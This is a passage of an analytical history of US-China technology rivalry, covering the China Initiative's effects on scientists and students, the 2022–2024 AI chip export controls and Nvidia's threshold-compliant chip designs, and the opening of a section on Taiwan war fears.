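In 2018, the year of the ZTE ban, the US government also began investigating scientists who worked with China. Until then, research had been one of the easiest parts of the relationship to defend. The two countries signed a science and technology cooperation agreement in January 1979, the month they established diplomatic relations. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 2010s each country was the other's largest research partner. About a third of the foreign students in American doctoral programmes in science and engineering came from China, and a quarter of American papers in those fields had at least one author based in China.

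The United States and China can both benefit from a published finding, as they can from a published AI model. Chinese researchers got to work with leading scientists in fields that Americans dominated. American researchers got access to equipment and data in China, and many recruited graduate students through their Chinese colleagues. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, US policymakers once saw this collaboration as a source of "competitive renewal" for the United States.

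The same closeness could look like dependence. In *Scientific Isolation?* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that, among papers in the most-cited 5% of journals, about half of China's had an author who held or had held a post in the United States, and about a third of America's had an author who held or had held one in China. A government expecting a long rivalry could read those figures as a measure of how much it was giving away, or how much it would lose if the other side stopped cooperating.

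### Espionage and undisclosed funding

American officials had good reason to worry about theft. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) analyzes 152 incidents, 74% of which occurred between 2010 and 2020. In one incident in 2003, hackers took data on nuclear weapons tests and stealth aircraft from a naval base in California. The increase may partly reflect better reporting and Washington's greater willingness to name China, according to the survey.

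Universities presented a less obvious problem. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) accepts that scientists can legitimately move between countries and that innovation benefits when they do, but it argues that Beijing acquires technology under cover of collaboration as well as through hacking and theft by employees. Chinese recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program offered academics abroad money and laboratories in China. Joining one was generally legal, but scientists with US federal grants had to declare their other funding and posts. Hiding a second laboratory could do harm even if nothing was stolen, because the agency paying for the first could not tell whether another government was funding the same work or had a claim on the results.

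Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the Justice Department's China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative, a figure that Flynn and colleagues use. Only a small share included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Many of the others concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a researcher had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income.

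In one of the serious cases, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in November 2021 of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his ties to China and hiding income he received from a Chinese university. Axios reported that the guilty verdicts ranged from clear theft to what looked like minor administrative lapses. It quoted Emily Weinstein of CSET, who thought treating a case like Lieber's as espionage did "more harm than good". In 2025 Lieber took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

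Other cases ended without convictions. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* that Chen then moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The case was meant to protect American technology, but it led a researcher to leave one of the fields the country most wanted to protect.

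Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In the speech announcing this, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He also said that the threat from the Chinese government "stands apart", and pointed to four recent espionage prosecutions and to thefts ranging from chip technology to seeds. Prosecutors would now weigh whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the information left out mattered, and whether the omission affected national or economic security.

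It is harder to establish whether the department had been biased. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a law review study of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, found disparities that may mean prosecutors charged innocent Asian defendants more often than others. Its data could not rule out that rates of offending also differed.

Most of the affected scientists never went to court. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists between 2018 and 2020, and at least 54 reportedly lost their jobs, according to CSIS. The agency found omissions and false statements in grant reports, though years of lax enforcement may have encouraged them. NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, as *Pandora's Box* records. The Daily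 Northwestern reported in 2025 that similar investigations had continued and that Congress had considered reviving the Initiative.

### Visas, data laws and a narrower agreement

Washington also restricted which Chinese students and researchers could enter the country. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any institution that supported "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The order judged applicants mainly by where they had studied or worked, but the government published no list of the institutions it covered. President Biden kept the order in force.

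Beijing made its own research less accessible. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires official checks before "important data" leaves the country. In April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and some official statistics. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect that July, extended the definition of espionage to obtaining documents or data related to "national security and interests", without specifying those interests. A foreign scholar could no longer be sure that an interview or a borrowed data set was legal. Like the American visa order, these laws were defensive but made ordinary researchers look like possible agents. Each government could cite the other's rules to justify its own.

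The 1979 agreement barely survived. The two governments had usually renewed it every five years, but when it came due in August 2023, some Republicans in Congress wanted to end it. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024, then signed a new five-year version that December. The new version covers only basic research, excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, and adds terms on the safety of visiting researchers and equal access to data. It governs work between government agencies, so universities can collaborate without it. The narrower scope fits a concern for relative gains, since the two governments kept cooperating where neither could easily use the results against the other.

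### How scientists in the United States fared

Surveys leave little doubt that the investigations frightened scientists. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) drew on a survey of more than a thousand scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 35% felt unwelcome in the United States and 65% worried about working with colleagues in China, according to figures that the online data project *China Initiative Still Haunted* took from the survey. Some, especially in engineering and computer science, considered avoiding federal grants, although an overwhelming majority wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, in which 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had cut a collaboration short. The most common reason was wanting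 to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. But frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer such surveys, and fear alone does not show that research suffered.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on research itself. It compares 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group after the NIH investigations began from the change in the other, so that anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

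Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, the average fell by 0.96 among scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 among the rest, a relative loss of about 9% for the first group. Adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity raised the estimate to 10.5%. The number of medical and life-science papers fell by only about 2%, so these scientists published nearly as much, but their work was cited less.

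The two groups had similar trends until 2018 and diverged in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were larger in fields with more NIH money and more joint work with China. Both patterns suggest that the political tensions were responsible. But the data run through 2021, so they include pandemic years, when China's strict rules could have hurt its partners more than other scientists. Citations also cannot show whether the work got worse or other researchers became reluctant to cite it. The study covers medicine and biology, so it does not directly measure what happened in AI.

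Li and colleagues looked at funding across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal money a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Many in the first group changed topics, which reduced the loss of funding in less sensitive fields, but not in areas such as nanotechnology and electronics, nor for junior scientists or those of Asian descent. The data cover only grants awarded, so they don't show whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying.

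Defenders of the investigations could reply that some of these losses were intended, because a government worried about technology transfer wants fewer risky projects, but that argument is stronger for electronics than for most of medicine. Jia and colleagues found losses at most of the institutions they examined. The losses were no worse at institutions known to have had a scientist under investigation, so many of the affected scientists had probably never been suspected.

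### Fewer students in both directions

Ethnically Chinese doctoral students also became 15% less likely to enrol in the United States after 2016, and those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many chose other English-speaking countries instead. Flynn and colleagues found this using the public CVs of 129,223 people around the world who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019.

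The decline began two years before the China Initiative and was steeper in Republican-leaning states. A broader chilling effect extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. The study therefore attributes the decline more to perceived hostility than to any particular rule. Its design can't isolate the effect of one policy, and people who post their CVs may not be typical. Still, the findings imply that ending the Initiative was unlikely to bring the students back.

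The number of Chinese students at American colleges has not returned to its 2019–20 peak of about 372,000. It was 254,458 in 2025–26, 4% lower than a year earlier, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). Rivalry with China explains only part of the recent fall, since the number of Indian students dropped by 6% in the same year. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that nearly nine in ten colleges surveyed in autumn 2026 said the visa process had hurt foreign enrolment.

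American policy on Chinese students has also been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department suspended student visa interviews, and when it resumed them it examined applicants' social media more closely (UA.News' *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*). Marco Rubio, by then secretary of state, promised that month to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By August Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked a rule that would have limited foreign students' stays to four years. A few weeks later the administration proposed charging colleges up to $100,000 for each foreign student they recommend for work after graduation.

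Far fewer Americans study in China. Only 1,749 earned academic credit there in 2023–24, compared with more than 11,600 a year before the pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?*. On a visit to the White House in September 2026, Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to China over the next five years for study and exchanges. He said China's rejuvenation and "making America great again" could "go hand in hand", according to Business Standard's *Xi Jinping invites 100,000 young Americans for exchanges, study in China*. Xinhua's *Chinese initiative gives fresh momentum to China-U.S. youth exchanges* (2026) credits an earlier invitation with bringing more than 50,000 young Americans to China, two and a half years ahead of schedule. Xinhua is a state news agency, and its total includes people who came for sports events and cultural visits as well as courses.

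Critics of the exchanges worry about surveillance, propaganda and limits on what students may say. Supporters fear that Washington will run short of officials and scholars who know China firsthand. That shortage would worsen the security dilemma, since fewer people there could judge what Beijing intends.

### Whether China lost as well

Research by Aghion and colleagues suggests that the loss of cooperation hurt scientists in China as well as American science, which would not be expected in a zero-sum contest. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had depended heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had depended on Europeans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and the first group's papers in top journals fell by about 9%. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors as often as before, but less accomplished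 ones. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

The study also estimates that without the fall in joint work, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This rough calculation attributes the whole fall to American policy, although the pandemic was also keeping scientists apart. China's total output fell by only about 4% by the same calculation, and the country kept rising in the rankings.

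Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive, while researchers in China who had relied on American science lost little or nothing. The two findings can be reconciled because the studies measure different kinds of reliance. Flynn and colleagues identified researchers in China who had cited American work, which they could still read. Aghion and colleagues identified those who had written papers with Americans, whose collaboration was harder to replace.

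Jia and colleagues also compared the growth of each field in the United States and China with its growth in 48 other countries. Fields in which American scientists with Chinese ties lost more citations grew more slowly in both countries. Where the estimated loss was 10 points larger, growth was about 3 points lower in the United States and 5 points lower in China. This is a correlation, and something else may have slowed the same fields in both places. But a transfer of advantage from one country to the other would have slowed growth in one and raised it in the other.

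On balance, the evidence suggests that both countries lost, which counts against seeing scientific competition as strictly zero-sum. It is unclear which lost more. Aghion and colleagues expect greater damage in China, because 146,000 researchers there had American collaborators in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. The movement of people suggests the opposite, because the United States lost students and scientists it would otherwise have kept, some of whom went to third countries. An official who cared only about relative gains could not tell from these studies whether the policy had worked.

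These measurements cover only published science, so they do not count any thefts the investigations prevented. If the investigations kept one important weapons technology from China, Washington might reasonably consider the damage justified. But the government could have prosecuted spies such as Xu without prosecuting Chen, and a narrower effort could have kept much of the security benefit with less harm to both countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, favours strict controls on the most sensitive technologies but still wants to make it easier for the best foreign scientists and engineers to come to the United States and stay. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he calls this clearly in the national interest, given how many of the country's AI engineers were born abroad.

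## October 2022: the chip controls and their unsettled purpose

The strict controls that Sullivan defends date mainly from 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The Trump administration had penalised Chinese companies one at a time. The officials behind the new rule agreed that China should not have the best chips, but over the next three years they and their supporters gave several reasons for withholding them.

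### The commission's ideas reach the White House

Much of the thinking behind the controls came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 2021 report, about 750 pages long, recommended export controls to hold China back. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal summary, quotes the commission's warning that a rival "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare" if it beat the United States in semiconductors over the long term or suddenly cut off the American supply. American factories made only 12% of the world's chips and none of the most advanced, so the warning concerned America's own dependence as well as China's progress.

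Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that its staff had realised the chip supply chain contained a chokepoint. The Trump administration had already shown how to use it with a 2020 rule on foreign-made chips, which stopped a Taiwanese factory from serving Huawei.

Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan were reaching similar conclusions at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, where they co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with McGuire and CSET's director, Jason Matheny. They began with controls on equipment, then added AI chips and a new version of the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from taking over the sales. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect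 of the policy. One from the Commerce Department said the team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

Former officials remember Biden asking for narrow chip controls and telling them to "use a scalpel". But on economic and technological competition with China more broadly, he said to "go for the jugular", according to four people who knew of his instructions.

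Biden approved the controls in early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands about joining them went slowly. Nvidia was preparing for full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added to the urgency, although a former official denied that the controls were a response to them. Later that month the administration told Nvidia privately that it would need licences to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

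### Sullivan abandons the sliding scale

Sullivan had told the commission's summit in July 2021 that he was not sure the stakes of the rivalry could be higher (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). He applied this view to export controls in a speech in Washington on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said that a lead of about two generations, the goal under the sliding scale, was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

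His reason was that these chips are foundational. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" because progress in each speeds up work in many other fields. If better chips lead to better weapons, medicines and software, a two-generation lead in chips could grow into a much larger lead in those fields.

The new goal, the largest possible lead, has no obvious stopping point. Under the sliding scale, officials could measure the gap and allow a sale if it was wide enough. Under the new goal, they would count any Chinese advance as a loss, even when American companies were advancing too, as in a strictly zero-sum game where only the margin matters. Sullivan applied the idea to a few technologies rather than the whole U.S.-China relationship, but much of a modern economy depends on them.

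Sullivan also gave export controls a more aggressive role. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off Russia's chip supplies, and he said Russia had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The plan for China had helped inspire the measures against Russia. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China.

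Kevin Wolf, the former official who had launched the ZTE case, thought the speech had changed what "national security" meant in export controls. In Schneider and Zhang's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022), he said that since the Cold War, controls had covered items with an identifiable link to weapons, such as a chip hardened against radiation or a component tuned to a military radar frequency. The new approach covered items several steps removed from weapons, on the reasoning that modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which require special machines and people who know how to run them. Wolf, by then a lawyer for many of the affected companies, approved of this reasoning but acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of uses for the newly controlled items were commercial.

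### What the October rule restricted

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and improve autonomous weapons, to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. The bureau put much of the rule into force immediately, without asking for public comment. Wolf suspected that officials feared Chinese companies would stockpile whatever they expected to lose access to.

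The first part of the rule covers AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above a set performance limit, or any computer containing one, and the bureau will normally deny the licence. This requirement applies to every buyer in the country, including American companies with data centres there. Earlier restrictions aimed only at the military had worked poorly. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university obtained them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* reports that American companies had generally obeyed the earlier restrictions, but resellers inside China still got the chips to the armed forces.

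The second part covers supercomputers. Exporters need a licence to supply even ordinary chips if they know the chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined this as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, in a space of up to about 1,180 cubic metres. By Nvidia's peak figure for 64-bit calculations, about 5,100 A100s would be enough, so the definition could cover a large commercial AI cluster as well as a weapons laboratory's machine. The bureau also tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and AI companies such as SenseTime, which is known for facial recognition.

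The third part is meant to stop China from making such chips itself. It requires a licence to send certain advanced machines, mostly ones that deposit extremely thin layers of metal, anywhere in China. Factories that make advanced chips face much stricter limits, with separate thresholds for logic chips, which do calculations, and the two main types of memory chip. The threshold for logic chips is a three-dimensional transistor design that manufacturers adopted at about the 16- or 14-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Once a Chinese factory crosses one of these thresholds, it needs a licence for anything under American jurisdiction, including basic tools and spare parts. Foreign-owned factories in China get a more lenient review, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year licences.

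The last part of the controls requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory develop or make advanced chips, even if the equipment has no American content. An American engineer who repairs a foreign machine in Shanghai without a licence could therefore break the law. The bureau based this rule on its power to stop Americans from assisting foreign weapons programmes. It argued that because Beijing mixes civilian and military industry, it was too hard for an engineer to know where the chips would end up. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry soon resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

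Gregory Allen explained that month in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that these restrictions depend on one another. When Nvidia disclosed its new licence requirements in September, critics objected that Washington was handing Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, who could use the money to catch up. The full rule addressed this objection by stopping those designers from having their best chips made abroad. Factories in China would lack the machines to make those chips. Chinese toolmakers could try to build these machines, but the rule also restricted the American components they would need.

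A foreign supplier could still undermine the controls by selling China a machine that did not depend on American technology. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, called the decision to act alone a "down payment" that would show allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to introduce their own controls, though narrower ones than Washington wanted. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said the Japanese government accepted the lost profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States.

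### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. It reached the first if the number of operations it could do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it worked with, was at least 4,800. Multiplying by bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. It reached the second if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

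Nvidia's data sheet lists 624 trillion operations a second for the A100 at 8 bits. Multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The result is the same at 16 bits, where the listed speed is 312 trillion. Nvidia also advertises twice these speeds for calculations that can skip many zeros, but the rule doesn't count that shortcut. The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip reached both limits and needed a licence.

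The link limit was meant to spare chips for video games, which may do a great deal of arithmetic but usually work alone. Developers of large AI models connect thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. But the link limit also gave Nvidia an easy way around the rule. For China, it made the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic performance but needed no licence because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to produce the H800. By the figures usually reported, the H800 scored about 15,800 on the arithmetic measure, more than three times the limit, and was still legal. Slower links leave the processors waiting longer for one another, although programmers can recover some of the lost time by dividing the work differently.

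Officials spent months debating where to set the new threshold. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea. In October 2023 the department removed link speed from the test, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence.

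The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have stayed under the limit by selling many small, efficient chips to do the work of one large one. A chip scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters had to notify the department before selling a middle group of chips, and might then need a licence. This group included chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

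Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just outside all these categories. Its reported speed of 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits gives a score of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 mark. Its area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, also under the limit for a chip with that score. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's. The H20 could do only about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but its memory was faster. It was therefore much weaker for training models but still useful for running finished ones, which often depends more on memory speed.

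| Chip | Arithmetic score | Links (GB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 limits | Licence needed under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2023 rule also covered the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Allen had pointed out a year earlier that the original controls left these out, warning that Chinese cloud companies could buy extra chips for data centres in countries such as India and smuggle them home. The original controls were also supposed to stop Chinese factories at 14 nanometres, but by September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had used older lithography machines and built up each fine pattern from several simpler exposures.

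In December 2024 the department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. After reports that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, the department published another rule to increase scrutiny of chip factories. Thea Kendler, who had helped run the controls, said officials had done their best with information that kept changing, so they had to "constantly update" the rules. Companies do look for the cheapest way around any limit, but Raimondo's dispute with the White House arose because her department and the others disagreed about how good a chip China should be allowed to buy. Better information about chips could not settle that disagreement.

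### A small yard or a stranglehold

Sullivan called his approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would control few technologies, but strictly. When he presented the new National Security Strategy that October, he said that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard so that rivals could not use American and allied technology to undermine American and allied security (Ambrose, 2022, *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*).

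Allen read the same rule as the start of a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. He pointed out that it would hurt existing production as well as deny China future advances. SMIC, which already had a 14-nanometre production line, and the memory maker YMTC, which was already making advanced chips, would both lose access to American parts and repair staff. He thought Washington was trying to put these lines out of business, along with most of the 28 organisations under tighter restrictions. Matthew Reynolds, in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, also found that the rule was meant to degrade China's existing abilities, unlike earlier controls.

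Allen called the policy "astutely targeted" and wanted the government to close its remaining gaps. He also expected Washington to keep the performance limits fixed, the reverse of the sliding scale, so that the chips available to China would fall further behind each year as chips elsewhere improved.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Sullivan's phrase is about how many products the government controls, while Allen's is about what happens to the companies that make or need them. The rule left alone most of China's chip industry, which makes older chips for cars and household appliances, and Wolf saw no broad attempt to separate the two economies. But controls on a few products can still do great damage if many other industries need those products, and Sullivan had chosen chips for that reason. The controls also expanded between 2022 and 2024, as officials added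 chips, factories and memory that they had at first left out.

Allen's reading doesn't settle what the controls were for either. A ban on selling chips to China works only while China can't make its own, so any government serious about the ban would want to hold back Chinese chipmaking, whether it was worried about missiles, advanced AI or economic rivalry. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra described the task as keeping control of chipmaking technology while China still lacked its own. Raimondo, whose department enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

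### From weapons to the number of AI systems

The official purpose of the October 2022 chip controls was to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons and surveillance. Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive. Less than two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many more people in Washington began to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. By June 2023, Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* described the controls' aim as keeping Chinese AI companies "behind the curve".

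The change is hard to date precisely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, places it before the October rule, saying that a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular, and then a policy of slowing China down. Transformer also attributes the first controls partly to concern about AGI, and notes that Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford. Sullivan's September speech supports the view that the aims were broader than weapons from the beginning, because he wanted the largest possible lead in chips and put AI among the technologies that would matter most. But private beliefs about AGI are hard to document, and the published justification for the rule did not depend on them.

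In the summer of 2025, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, told Sullivan, who had left office in January, that the defence of the controls had moved through three stages. At first the controls were supposed to deny China the most advanced military uses of AI. When that looked unrealistic, the goal became to stop China from building frontier models, and when that looked doubtful too, defenders hoped at least to limit how many AI systems China could run. Labenz cited Lennart Heim, a researcher closely associated with the controls, as arguing that the United States might field ten times as many AI workers as China. Labenz said this no longer looked like a small yard but like denying China the general economic benefits of AI, and that an ordinary Chinese person might reasonably ask whether America was trying to take away their AI doctor.

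Sullivan replied that the underlying aim had stayed the same. He said advanced chips help produce a national security advantage, and he saw no reason to hand them to a serious competitor. Some of that advantage comes from specific weapons and some from "super powerful AI" with many military and intelligence uses. He agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had affected the policy and "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He said he did not want to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and did not expect the controls to do so. But he saw no enforceable way to sell chips for medicine while withholding them from the army, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military.

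Sullivan said he did not know the context of Heim's estimate and could not comment on it directly. He instead discussed which country would develop AGI first. He wanted it to be the United States, and thought that denying China the best chips would help. He listed military and intelligence capabilities and tools of economic coercion among the benefits of leading.

His answer is consistent only because "national security advantage" is broad enough to cover all three stages, which in practice call for different controls. If the aim is to keep chips out of weapons, a licence for a hospital is acceptable as long as officials can verify where the chips are, which Sullivan doubted they could do. If the aim is to slow frontier models, controls need to focus on powerful chips with fast links that can train one large model together. If the aim is to limit how many AI systems China can run, nearly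 every capable chip matters, including a hospital's chips that the military never uses and the H20, which is poor at training but good at running models.

The changing performance limits do not match these three aims neatly. The 2022 test of link speed suited a concern with supercomputers and large training runs. The 2023 rule caught more training chips but allowed the H20, which had fast links and memory. Officials restricted sales of separate memory chips in 2024, but the H20 was still legal to sell to China when Biden left office. Limiting how many AI systems China could run was therefore more an argument supporters made for the controls than the principle officials designed them around.

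### How Beijing read the controls

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". The government called the rule "technological bullying", but at first did little else, perhaps because the Communist Party was about to hold its most important congress in five years. In his report to the congress on 16 October, Xi referred several times to self-reliance in science and technology. Reynolds predicted that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief, held since the ZTE and Huawei cases, that the United States meant to contain China and block its rise.

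Xi raised the subject with Biden when they met in Bali on 14 November. He said that starting a technology war and cutting supply chains served "no one's interests", and that China opposed turning economic ties and scientific exchanges into weapons. In December China brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

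In March 2023 Xi went further, telling members of China's national political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, and that this had created severe challenges for its development. Chinese leaders had usually left such direct accusations to their officials and newspapers. Xi was speaking about American policy as a whole, but the chip controls were its clearest recent example.

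Sullivan told Labenz that he did not want a cold war, and he rejected a comparison between the controls and the oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. He also thought Beijing largely believed its own claim that the controls were futile because China would soon make better chips. But Chinese officials could point to Sullivan's speech about the largest possible lead and to a rule that was already disrupting working factories. Even if they accepted that his motives were defensive, they had good reason to expect more restrictions, because the American goal implied no level of Chinese technology that would satisfy Washington. Beijing might in principle have answered a purely military concern with inspections or a firmer separation between civilian companies and the army, but it had no comparable concession to offer a government that wanted China as far behind as possible.

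## 2022 to 2024: fear of war over Taiwan and in military AI

The October 2022 controls cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets, and officials accepted the loss partly because they were thinking about war. A lead in chips is normally a commercial matter, but it becomes a question of survival if war is possible, AI could affect who wins, and each side plans for the worst because it can't find out what the other's armed forces are doing with AI. By 2024 many officials in both capitals reasoned this way, with some evidence.

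### Why each side thinks war is possible

Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island.

In August 2022, two months before the chip controls, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. China responded with large military exercises, which the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes. At least 182 Chinese aircraft entered the zone where Taiwan tracks approaching planes, and at least four ballistic missiles flew over the island itself, the first ever to do so. Flights into the zone then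 became routine, rising from 972 in 2021 to about 2,771 in 2024.

China was also building up its forces. Its announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as party leader. The US Defense Department estimated that China had nuclear warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States still had far more, with 3,708 in early 2024 according to an estimate cited by RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school.

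In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, according to Radio Free Asia's *CIA director*. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. In a television interview later that month, which DW reported, he said China seemed unsure whether it could succeed.

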